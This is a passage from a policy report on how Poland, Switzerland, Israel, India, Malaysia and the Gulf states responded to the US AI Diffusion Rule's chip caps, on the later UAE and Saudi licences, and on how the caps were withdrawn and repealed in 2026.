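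Standerski admitted that Poland did not yet need more chips than the cap allowed. He told Polish radio that the country was using less than 10% of the new limit, Notes from Poland (2025) reported, which means fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. He said the cap would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next, but would be a problem in the long term. He also objected to the uncertainty of depending on Washington's permission, which a larger cap would not have removed. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) translates his remarks that the classification ran until 2027 but a new administration might rearrange it completely, which made public procurement hard to plan. CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025) quotes him on the "arbitrary nature" of American decisions.

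Other ministers were mostly offended. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital minister, said the decision showed that Washington "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a report by the Polish state news agency PAP. He added that the United States had not informed Poland in advance, and his ministry said nobody had ever consulted it. The White House had described months of engagement with foreign partners. Both accounts can be true if Poland was not one of them.

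One member of parliament asked Standerski what the ministry had done to get Poland's limit raised from 50,000 chips to 100,000, and whether it had prepared any control or transparency measures to offer the Americans as a guarantee. BIS was prepared to double a country's cap in return for such measures. Standerski replied at length about Poland's efforts to get out of the second category, but he described no request for a higher cap and no guarantees. He said the government was analysing the rule and would submit its position by 15 May.

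Another member asked whether Poland had brought the cap on itself by failing to pass a cybersecurity law that would exclude "high-risk suppliers", a term that in European debates usually refers to Chinese firms such as Huawei. The question was relevant because the rule's conditions for approved data centres had a lot to do with Chinese equipment. In his answer of 2 March, Standerski (2025) didn't address the missing law. He argued instead that Poland already deserved trust, citing among other things a 1.5 billion zloty programme for local government cybersecurity and cooperation with the FBI and the National Security Agency.

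Poland could also have gained computing power without using its cap. Standerski (2025) told a third member on 16 February that the government was working to increase Poland's share in LUMI AI with €10 million from the science ministry. The supercomputer was planned for 2026 in Finland, a listed ally. He presented the project as part of Poland's AI plans and did not suggest it was a way around the rule.

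Polish industry and academia also complained, in stronger terms. The Polish Information Processing Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025) asked Washington to move Poland to the first category. The founder of Synerise, an AI start-up, said the classification might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the rule to mean that second-tier countries should "forget about developing their own superintelligence". His reading was the closest of the three to what BIS had written about keeping frontier training in the United States and allied countries.

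Several of these people misunderstood the limit, which was 50,000 chips in total over three years. The society thought it covered two years, and the question about doubling it was based on 50,000 a year. Standerski gave the correct limit but listed Luxembourg as exempt, when it was capped like Poland.

By March 2025, Standerski thought there was a "big chance" that Poland would join the first tier. GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*, a repost of a Reuters story, adds that Gawkowski had raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris. Two months later the United States dropped the caps for every country, and some Polish politicians credited Karol Nawrocki, a presidential candidate who had recently met Trump. Polish Radio's Washington correspondent dismissed this, pointing out that Reuters had reported in April that Trump saw chip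 policy as something to trade in wider negotiations (Polish Radio, 2025). It is hard to credit any single government, since Washington never moved Poland or any other country up a tier.

### Switzerland and Israel

In remarks quoted by Swissinfo, Swiss economics minister Guy Parmelin called the classification "difficult to understand" and told a newspaper that Switzerland first needed to know the reason for it. He asked whether the United States had security concerns or wanted to slow down Swiss development. He also argued that the restriction would hurt the United States, which needs the innovations produced by research at ETH Zurich, a technical university that relies heavily on Nvidia chips.

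Switzerland then hired Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington, for half a million francs to gain access to the people who could change the decision, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland fights to keep access to AI chips*. The head of the government's economic affairs office also travelled to Washington that spring for talks on chips and other issues.

On 2 April 2025, the Swiss government tightened its own export controls on new technologies with military uses. In *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025), it explained that international negotiations on such controls had stalled and that it wanted Switzerland's rules to match those of its main trading partners. The change would have helped the Swiss case, since CSIS and Gibson Dunn had both attributed the list of allies to differences in export controls, but the government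 did not present it as a promise made in return for chips.

Israel had more reason than Switzerland to feel demoted, because BIS had treated it as a close partner and exempted it from the 2023 chip controls. Ynetnews' *Left out of the future* reported that the Israeli parliament's innovation committee held an emergency meeting on the decision. At a separate discussion attended by several ministries, one speaker blamed the ranking on a lack of American trust in Israel's cybersecurity. She wanted the government to use the 120 days before the rule applied to find ways to improve Israel's position, according to CTech.

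Israel's government took a similar approach. Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* quotes the economy ministry saying it was developing "legislative tools that will meet current US standards". This is the clearest example of a capped government offering to change its laws in response to the rule. However, the ministry aimed to improve Israel's standing, and it did not mention the doubled cap that BIS had offered in return for assurances.

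In February, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu talked to senior American officials about taking Israel off the capped list and said afterwards that "they plan doing it". Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* cited less optimistic sources, who expected Washington to first demand regulations to stop technology from leaking to China and thought it might make the change part of a wider Middle East agreement. Chip access would then have been one item among several in Israel's negotiations, as it was for the Gulf states. Commerce dropped the caps before these predictions could be tested, and Israel's finance minister praised the decision.

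### India

India was the largest country under a cap, but its IT ministry said little about it in public. Three days after the rule came out, unnamed officials told the news agency PTI that ministries were evaluating its impact, according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025).

In March 2025, two members of the Indian parliament asked whether the government had assessed how the American restrictions would affect the cost of chips and India's access to them. The reply from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), *एआई चिपों पर अमरीकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* (2025), describes India's own AI programmes over several pages but does not address the restrictions. In July, another member asked whether India had approached Washington for a better classification or an exemption. In *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात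 पर अमेरिकी निबंधनों का प्रभाव* (2025), MeitY replied only that the United States had issued the rule in January and cancelled it on 13 May, before turning again to its own programmes.

Abhishek Singh, a senior official in the same ministry who runs the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, said in an interview that India was in talks with the US about easing the curbs (Grover, *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*). "Easing" could mean a higher cap, a move to the exempt group or simpler licences. The ministry's answers to parliament do not make clear which of these India wanted.

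On 13 February 2025, a month after the rule came out, Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi publicly promised a joint "Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure". One of its goals was to speed up the building of American AI infrastructure in India, which was difficult to reconcile with the rule's limit of 50,000 chips. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) wrote in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* that the predominant view in India was that the rule would undermine two of the roadmap's key goals.

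Their article reports on a meeting that the think tank Carnegie India held in April with companies, lawyers and officials from both countries. An executive from an American chip company predicted that India would soon exceed its cap, because roughly 17,000 newer chips would use it up. That is close to the 19,750 B200 chips that BIS's formula allows. The participants still considered the reasons for the rule sound. They recommended simpler requirements, and caps based on a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States.

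This was advice from a meeting, not Indian policy, but it is the only proposal in this episode for a cap that a large country might have agreed to. It would also have changed the policy radically. If India had received as many chips per person as Poland, its cap would have been about 2 million H100s, more than half the number SemiAnalysis expected all the capped countries combined to be able to power in 2027.

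Whether India would have reached the cap depends on which chips count. The IndiaAI Mission aimed to provide researchers and companies with at least 10,000 GPUs (the chips that most AI systems run on) at subsidised prices.

| Date | GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|
| Target | 10,000 |
| January 2025 | more than 18,000 |
| March 2025 | 14,517 |
| March 2026 | 38,231 |

The January figure comes from Digital India's *UnionMinister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The lower March figure comes from the ministry's answer to parliament and covers what ten approved cloud companies had offered. Lokmat Times (2026) reported the latest figure. The 38,231 chips would equal about three quarters of the cap if they were all H100s, and nearly twice the cap if they were all B200s. The true total is probably well below the higher figure, because the mission counts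 chips of different kinds and any that reached India before 2025 would not have counted against the cap. Even so, a single government programme was on course to need a large part of the country's allowance by its second year.

Private plans were much bigger. Reliance, India's most valuable company, intended to build a 1-gigawatt AI data centre with Nvidia in Gujarat, according to Outlook Business. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it could power about 710,000 H100s, roughly 14 times the country cap. IESA, India's electronics and semiconductor industry body, expected little harm in the short term but thought uncertainty over licences could delay large projects, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the computer company HCL, told Digital Terminal that the rule brought back "the old licensing regime",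 meaning the permits Indian businesses needed for almost everything before 1991.

*Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, took a calmer view. It pointed out that an Indian company approved as a validated end user could have had 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, three times as many as the largest publicly known AI cluster of early 2025. But that many chips would have filled less than half of Reliance's site. And if approval required an arrangement between governments, as paragraph 12 of BIS's conditions suggests, India's private data centres would have depended on the government's diplomacy.

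That dependence became India's main concern after the caps had gone. Business Today (2026) presented the February 2026 interim trade deal between India and the United States as a way to protect India's access to GPUs. By then BIS had not been enforcing the caps for nine months, so the deal could not remove an existing limit, and its value was in making a new one less likely.

India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to organise friendly countries around AI supply chains outside China's control. The US ambassador announced in January 2026 that Washington would invite it. A year earlier, the rule's tiers had denied India the status of a trusted partner. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, took the invitation as recognition of that status, NDTV's *India Pax Silica Inclusion Reflects Strategic Trust* reported.

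At a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, India raised concerns that sudden American export restrictions could cut off advanced AI systems it had come to rely on. According to South Asian Herald (2026), Krishnan said afterwards that there was an understanding that the United States would not withdraw technology once it had provided it. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* described this as an American assurance. As Krishnan described it, the understanding covers AI technology in general and protects what India already has. It would not stop the United States from limiting what India can buy next, which is what the country cap would have done.

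### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysian ministers treated the rule as an inconvenience. On the day it came out, science minister Chang Lih Kang said the second tier was "not the most permissive but also not the most restrictive" and that ministries were discussing precautionary steps, The Star (2025) reported. *US AI Chip Export Restrictions Will Not Impact Malaysia’s Existing Data Centres* (Bernama, 2025) reported that three days later the deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, said the restrictions would not affect existing data centres and the government would wait and see. He was right about existing data centres, but the cap would have applied to planned ones.

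Malaysia was under more urgent pressure over suspicions, raised by American officials and in press reports, that smugglers were sending Nvidia chips through the country to China. In March, trade minister Zafrul Aziz said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and ensure they did not "suddenly move to another ship". He set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules, Fortune (2025) reported. Singapore prosecutors were meanwhile pursuing three men over servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia, in the $390 million fraud case that Anthropic cited. Malaysia was also investigating whether the shipments had broken its own laws, according to *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations under US pressure, FT reports* (Jaiswal, 2025).

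After news in May that Washington would revise the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it supported frameworks that promote "trust, national security and access to tech for responsible nations". The Star's *Miti welcomes US move to review AI chip export rules* (2025) quotes the minister as welcoming the review for the sake of the semiconductor industry. In July, the ministry imposed controls on the export and transit of advanced AI chips. The caps were no longer a threat by then, so Malaysia can't have imposed the controls to obtain a higher cap.

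Malaysia's response may have been mild for several reasons. Foreign cloud companies owned much of its planned capacity and could have sought approval to build outside the cap. The government had been accused of letting chips through to China, so it was badly placed to complain that Washington didn't trust it. Malaysia also had no alliance with the United States, so it had less reason to feel betrayed.

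### What they objected to and what they wanted

Sorting the official statements by complaint gives a lopsided result.

| Government | Main complaint | What it wanted | What it did or offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Ranking below other allies | Exempt status for every EU member | Raised it with the US commerce secretary |
| Poland | Ranking, lack of consultation, dependence on US permission | Exempt status | Diplomatic campaign; cited its security record |
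| Baltic states | Ranking | A solution to their exclusion from the exempt list | Offered to work with Brussels and Washington |
| Switzerland | Ranking without a stated reason | Reversal of the decision | Hired lobbyists; held talks |
| Israel | Ranking | Removal from the capped list | Began preparing laws to meet US standards |
| India | Dependence on US permission, raised in 2026 | "Easing" in 2025; secure access in 2026 | Talks, a joint roadmap and Pax Silica |
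| Malaysia | No strong complaint | Access for "responsible nations" | Task force on chip shipments |

Governments mostly talked about their ranking and who else was on the list, while companies and industry groups talked about the size of the cap. The governments' focus makes sense for countries that were far below their caps, but it also means that their protests are little evidence of whether 50,000 chips was an acceptable figure, or whether 200,000 would have been.

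These governments objected to their own place in the system, and none publicly argued that the United States should not cap any country. The EU wanted all its members to join the exempt group, which would have left India and Malaysia under the caps. Poland and Israel each wanted an exemption for themselves. BIS could have satisfied these governments by adding a few countries to the exempt list.

None of these countries publicly asked BIS to double its cap in return for assurances, although India may have discussed it in private. A government that asked for 100,000 chips would have implicitly accepted its place in the second tier, and it would have been negotiating over a rule that the new president might abandon. Countries like Poland, which had 90% of the cap unused, also had nothing to gain from a quick deal.

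Governments also said little about inspections. The rule would have imposed inspection duties on approved data centre companies, and governments had little reason to dispute these before any company had applied. Malaysia is the only one of these countries that Washington is known to have asked to monitor shipments more closely at the time, and its trade minister responded by setting up a task force.

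## The Gulf states and negotiated chip quantities

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia dealt with the caps by negotiating with Washington over how many chips they could buy. Their buyers had needed US licences for advanced chips since 2023, so both countries already had some experience.

### Licences before the caps

Nvidia disclosed in a 2023 filing that it would need licences to sell its flagship chips to some Middle Eastern countries, Nellis reports in *U.S. denies blocking chip sales to Middle East*. By May 2024, US officials were delaying or not answering licence applications for the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to a Bloomberg story in the trade journal AJOT. The officials were most concerned about large orders, though they had no firm definition of "large". They wanted time to decide who should run and guard the data centres, and feared that Chinese companies would use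 the chips remotely.

The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 had to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its operations to get past this, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

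The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", a contract between themselves that they drafted in consultation with both governments. Microsoft says the agreement commits them to meet or exceed US standards on physical and cyber security, export controls and customer checks. BIS later asked validated end users for much the same.

Under President Biden, Microsoft's licences let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft converts between chips the way BIS does, its total was about 107 million TPP, or 14% of the later country cap.

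### What the Gulf wanted

No Middle Eastern country was on the list of allies in January 2025, but observers cited in *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (Pasquali, 2025) said the rule had some benefits for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Buyers there were used to having their applications go unanswered, so a presumption of approval was arguably an improvement.

The best-documented Gulf response to the caps is Sheikh Tahnoon's trip to Washington in March 2025, which he made partly to press for easier access to Nvidia's chips. During his visit, the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) wrote in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that the pledge helped the UAE's case. Poland had cited its loyalty and its cybersecurity record, but had nothing comparable to offer.

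The Gulf states' plans far exceeded the caps. The 50,000 H100s allowed under a full country cap would need about 70 megawatts of electricity. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned a 500-megawatt facility with Nvidia, about seven times that amount. The UAE planned a 5-gigawatt campus, about 71 times the capped amount. Neither project would have fitted under even a doubled cap. However, both plans were announced in May 2025, when Commerce was already dropping the caps, so the planners had no reason to work within them.

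### The May 2025 agreements

President Trump began a tour of the Gulf on 13 May 2025, the day Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. American companies including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Oracle signed deals there worth tens of billions of dollars, according to *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told an audience in Riyadh that the United States could manage the security risks without blocking the spread of its chips, Reuters reported.

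Two days later in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the 5-gigawatt campus, which G42 would build. The terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserve the computing power for "US hyperscalers" (the largest American cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to work on tighter customer checks.

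The widely repeated figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from Hawkins and colleagues, who published it on 13 May, before the ceremony. Their anonymous sources described a deal that would let the UAE import that many of the most advanced chips each year until 2027, with one fifth going to G42 and the rest to US companies building in the UAE. According to the article, the two sides were still negotiating and the terms could change. The Next Web later described 500,000 a year as what the partnership permits, but the number appears in neither Commerce's November 2025 statement on the first G42 licence nor the July 2026 rule that eased the UAE's access, so it is best read as a reported negotiating position.

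The figure is at least internally consistent. G42's one-fifth share is 100,000 chips a year, or 300,000 for 2025 through 2027, and the same sources put G42's total at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 53,000 to 79,000 TPP per chip. Nvidia's GB300, the top chip of late 2025, has a TPP of 60,000 (15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second), so the estimate fits a mix of GB300s and a smaller number of Rubins.

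Hawkins and colleagues also reported that G42's total was about four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed it. That multiple fits a comparison with the rule's 2027 allowance for a validated end user, 320,000 H100-equivalents. G42's total would have been 20 to 30 times the country cap.

The American share departed even further from the rule. If US companies had sent 400,000 GB300s (about 1.5 million H100-equivalents) to the UAE in one year, they would have needed almost 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay within the 7% limit for a single capped country.

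### What Washington licensed

The approvals that followed were much slower and smaller. In September 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were negotiating to rent space on the campus, but none had signed, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). That month Microsoft got licences to send the UAE the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which by TPP is only about 5,000 of the GB300s it would actually ship. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that G42 was left out of the first round and insisted that it could safely house and own the chips.

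The U.S. Department of Commerce approved chip purchases by G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

| Quantity | Chip used for conversion | TPP | Country caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported UAE plan, per year: 500,000 | GB300 | 30 billion | 38 |
| G42's share of that plan, per year: 100,000 | GB300 | 6 billion | 7.6 |
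| Humain's stated goal, over three years: 600,000 | GB300 | 36 billion | 46 |
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025: 60,400 | A100 | 302 million | 0.4 |
| G42 licence, November 2025: 35,000 | GB300 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Humain licence, November 2025: 35,000 | GB300 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |

The cap covered three years, and over the same period the reported UAE plan would have totaled about 114 times the cap. If the chips had been H100s, which is unlikely given the phrase "the most advanced chips", the plan would have supplied 10 times the three-year cap each year.

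What counts as one GB300 is somewhat ambiguous, because Nvidia also uses the name for a module with more than one processor. Just Security's critical analysis *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. That is almost 2.9 kilowatts each, which is reasonable for one processor and its share of the building's power. If each GB300 had two processors, there would be only about 1.4 kilowatts per processor, roughly what the processor alone can draw.

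Each of the November licences was bigger than a doubled country cap. But G42's was about a third of what it had wanted for a single year, and Humain's was 6% of its three-year goal. G42 might have done better under the old rule. If BIS had approved it as a validated end user, it could have had 2.69 billion TPP by the second quarter of 2026 and 5.06 billion in 2027.

The split between Emirati and American owners also looks different from the plan. G42 got 87% of the quantities in these two UAE approvals and Microsoft got 13%, whereas the reported plan gave 20% to G42 and 80% to US companies. Other American firms may have unannounced licences. G42 (2025) also said it is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt part of the campus, for OpenAI, so an American company could end up using many of the chips that G42 owns.

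### Conditions and deliveries

Commerce said the approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the licences would not say what the requirements were.

In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's UAE clusters in breach of US export rules. The system was probably less advanced than this suggests, since in April the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department said a separate secure environment for the chips was already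 operational, and promised continued access "with demonstrable security compliance".

Investment in the United States was part of the deal, although its terms are vague. According to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, G42 said it would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) linked the approval to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories. The Commerce Department reportedly withheld the licences until it had pressed the UAE to fulfil its pledges, according to Just Security. None of these sources gives the number of chips allowed per dollar invested.

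Deliveries are harder to count than approvals. Just Security found that G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size before July 2026, and Humain had received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. Humain's customers were using AMD's MI355X chips by August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as "expected to operate in 2026".

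That same month Humain announced another 84 megawatts of AI computing capacity with Nvidia. An unnamed US customer will take 50 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the expansion at about 27,000 chips, starting with the GB300 generation and moving to Rubin in 2027. That is 2.1 times the rule's cap for one country if all the chips are GB300s, and 4.8 times if all are Rubins.

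War also slowed construction. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, and by September the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

### Diversion and moving AI capacity abroad

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected as soon as the talks became public. His committee had long warned about G42's ties to Huawei, and he said deals like this needed "verifiable guardrails". Some Pentagon officials had doubted that G42 would ever separate fully from China. In a post about his meeting with Sheikh Tahnoon, Sacks argued that China was catching up fast and that the country with the fastest-growing network of partners would win. His argument gives a reason to accept the risk but does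 little to show that the risk is small.

The objections grew in July 2026, when BIS let the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight US companies buy advanced chips for use in the UAE without a licence. *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* (Eastland and King) says the new rule "sets no caps". Chris McGuire, a former official in both the Trump and Biden administrations, called the UAE a potential "backdoor for China". Just Security pointed out that Commerce had restricted Chinese customers' remote use of the chips through licence conditions, so it lost those restrictions when it stopped requiring licences.

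Just Security's phrase "near-unfettered access" overstates the change. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the separate licence requirements for dangerous end uses and users, excludes state-owned companies unless BIS approves them by name, and lets G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027. BIS also has an export control officer in the country, but one officer cannot replace reporting conditions on tens of thousands of chips, and the rule contains no new reporting conditions. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive called some of the criticism "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security.

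McGuire thought the effect on supply mattered most. He argued that AI chips were already extremely scarce in the United States, so sending more to the UAE would slow construction at home. BIS wrote that the new access would not compromise the American build-out, but it gave no figures. G42's promise to match its UAE projects in America doesn't really resolve his concern either, because if chips are the bottleneck, an Emirati-funded data centre in America would compete with others for the same chips.

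Some critics doubt that security or supply decided the matter. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, months before the chip approvals. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that the purchase and later decisions in the UAE's favour raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg told Congress that the accusation wrongly assumes the UAE could not have got the chips otherwise, since Washington wants to export them. The Next Web noted that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. If the critics are right, the quantities are a poor guide to what another government could negotiate.

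### What kind of limit this was

Unlike the country cap, each November licence set a quantity for one company, which could then apply for more, so these quantities were closer to instalments than to limits. The reported plan for 500,000 chips a year was more like a negotiated country cap, because it set a total for the UAE and an end date, and divided the chips between owners.

The UAE is decent evidence that states will accept chip quantities they have negotiated. It was apparently willing to discuss a national total that gave its own champion, G42, only a fifth. It also accepted intrusive conditions. G42 removed Chinese equipment, promised Washington visibility into its data centres and accepted permissions that would expire, whereas Poland had objected to needing American permission at all. When Commerce licensed only 35,000 chips for G42, the UAE's ambassador called it "another milestone"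 in the partnership. By the summer of 2026, however, Just Security described Emirati leaders' growing frustration with the delays.

The counterargument is that a limit of 500,000 chips a year would have been easy to agree to because it would not have restrained anyone. At 2.9 kilowatts each, that many chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts of new data centre capacity every year. The first phase of Stargate UAE, due in 2026, is 200 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 chips, or a seventh of the limit.

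The 35,000 chips in G42's licence were few enough to limit the company, since they would fill only about half of those 200 megawatts. But the US Commerce Department chose that number after G42 had asked for far more, and slow approvals and deliveries may have held G42 back more than the number did. The quantity that the two governments reportedly discussed was too large to act as a limit. Neither figure is good evidence that a state will agree to hold fewer chips than it could buy and use.

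The UAE's concessions on control are better evidence. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies so that G42 can keep buying chips after April 2027. Under BIS's rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they have not become US companies by then. The UAE may therefore be more willing to give up ownership of its leading AI company than to accept a low limit on the number of chips in the country.

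## How the caps were withdrawn and what replaced them

The Commerce Department abandoned the caps on 13 May 2025, as President Trump began his tour of the Gulf. It announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading" them to "second-tier status". Poland, Switzerland and Israel had been making similar complaints for four months.

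A US agency has to issue a new rule to repeal an existing one, so a press release was not enough, and Commerce took 18 months to issue that rule. In the meantime, the cap of 790 million TPP stayed in the export regulations, and Commerce could in principle have resumed enforcing it at short notice.

Commerce had also promised a replacement, which it sent to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew in March. By May, a year after the announcement, the original rule was still in place but unenforced, and Commerce had issued no official replacement.

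### GAO's decision on non-enforcement

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to report to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject it through a special procedure.

Commerce argued that it had nothing to submit because it had made no final decision, and that the press release only opened a process that would end in a formal repeal. Commerce had been inconsistent about this at the time. In the PDF of the release, dated 12 May, it wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, but on the web page the next day it wrote "announced".

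GAO accepted Commerce's argument about the repeal but not about the non-enforcement policy. It knew of no steps Commerce had taken to repeal the rule through the normal rulemaking procedure, so there was no final repeal for Congress to review. But Commerce had already given the order to ignore the rule, without tying it to any draft, comment period or later decision. GAO therefore concluded on 12 May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

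Commerce also argued that agencies routinely choose how to use their enforcement powers. It cited GAO's 2018 decision on the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally, which GAO had treated as an internal matter. GAO replied that the border policy had not changed anyone's legal rights or duties. Commerce, by contrast, had suspended licence requirements, reporting duties and licence exceptions for a whole industry. GAO thought this was closer to a January 2026 case in which the federal regulator of credit unions stopped requiring some of them to disclose their income from overdraft fees. Commerce had also weakened its argument by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

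A 2024 GAO decision fits Commerce's case better. The Education Department had promised not to penalise student borrowers who missed payments for 12 months, and GAO found that the department did not need to tell Congress, because the payments remained due. Chip exporters' duties also remained in the regulations. However, the two cases seem different, because the Education Department told borrowers to keep paying if they could and said that penalties would return after a year, while Commerce behaved as if its rule no longer existed.

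The decision had little practical effect. GAO can't force an agency to comply, and Congress could have overturned the non-enforcement policy only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### Doubt about Chinese subsidiaries abroad

Non-enforcement also left companies unsure which licences they still needed. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced text in BIS's older chip controls, so lawyers could not work out the earlier requirements simply by ignoring the 2025 changes. Parts of the rule also codified earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster wrote that companies did not know whether those parts were still valid.

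One doubt was whether suppliers needed a licence to sell advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that they need one for sales to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap in enforcement. It also reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

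If the officials are right, the guidance only repeated existing law. The 18-month figure is doubtful either way, since non-enforcement had lasted only about twelve and a half months by then. But BIS had to clarify a basic point, which suggests that leaving the old rule in place caused confusion. BIS had cited sales to Chinese subsidiaries as one reason for a worldwide rule.

### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

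BIS repealed the caps in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the repeal last, after three sets of new controls. BIS justified it there in a few lines, writing that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and was formalising what it had announced in May 2025. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order on terminology.

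| Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips | Removed |
| Country caps | Removed |
| Licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models | Removed |
| A number of licence exceptions | Removed |
| Licence exception for chips sent for development, production or storage | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | Kept |

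BIS had a good reason to keep the last item. Its new controls apply to data centres "wherever located", including those in countries where buyers no longer need a licence. Without the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, BIS could not stop a company from shipping chips straight from Taiwan to a Warsaw data centre with Chinese customers. The exception for manufacturing is probably also more useful than before, since the new rule requires licences for Malaysia and Singapore, where chips may pass through factories on their way to customers elsewhere.

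BIS (2026) wrote in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is an odd statement from the agency responsible for export rules. It suggests that others in the administration had taken over chip policy, although BIS did not explain the arrangement.

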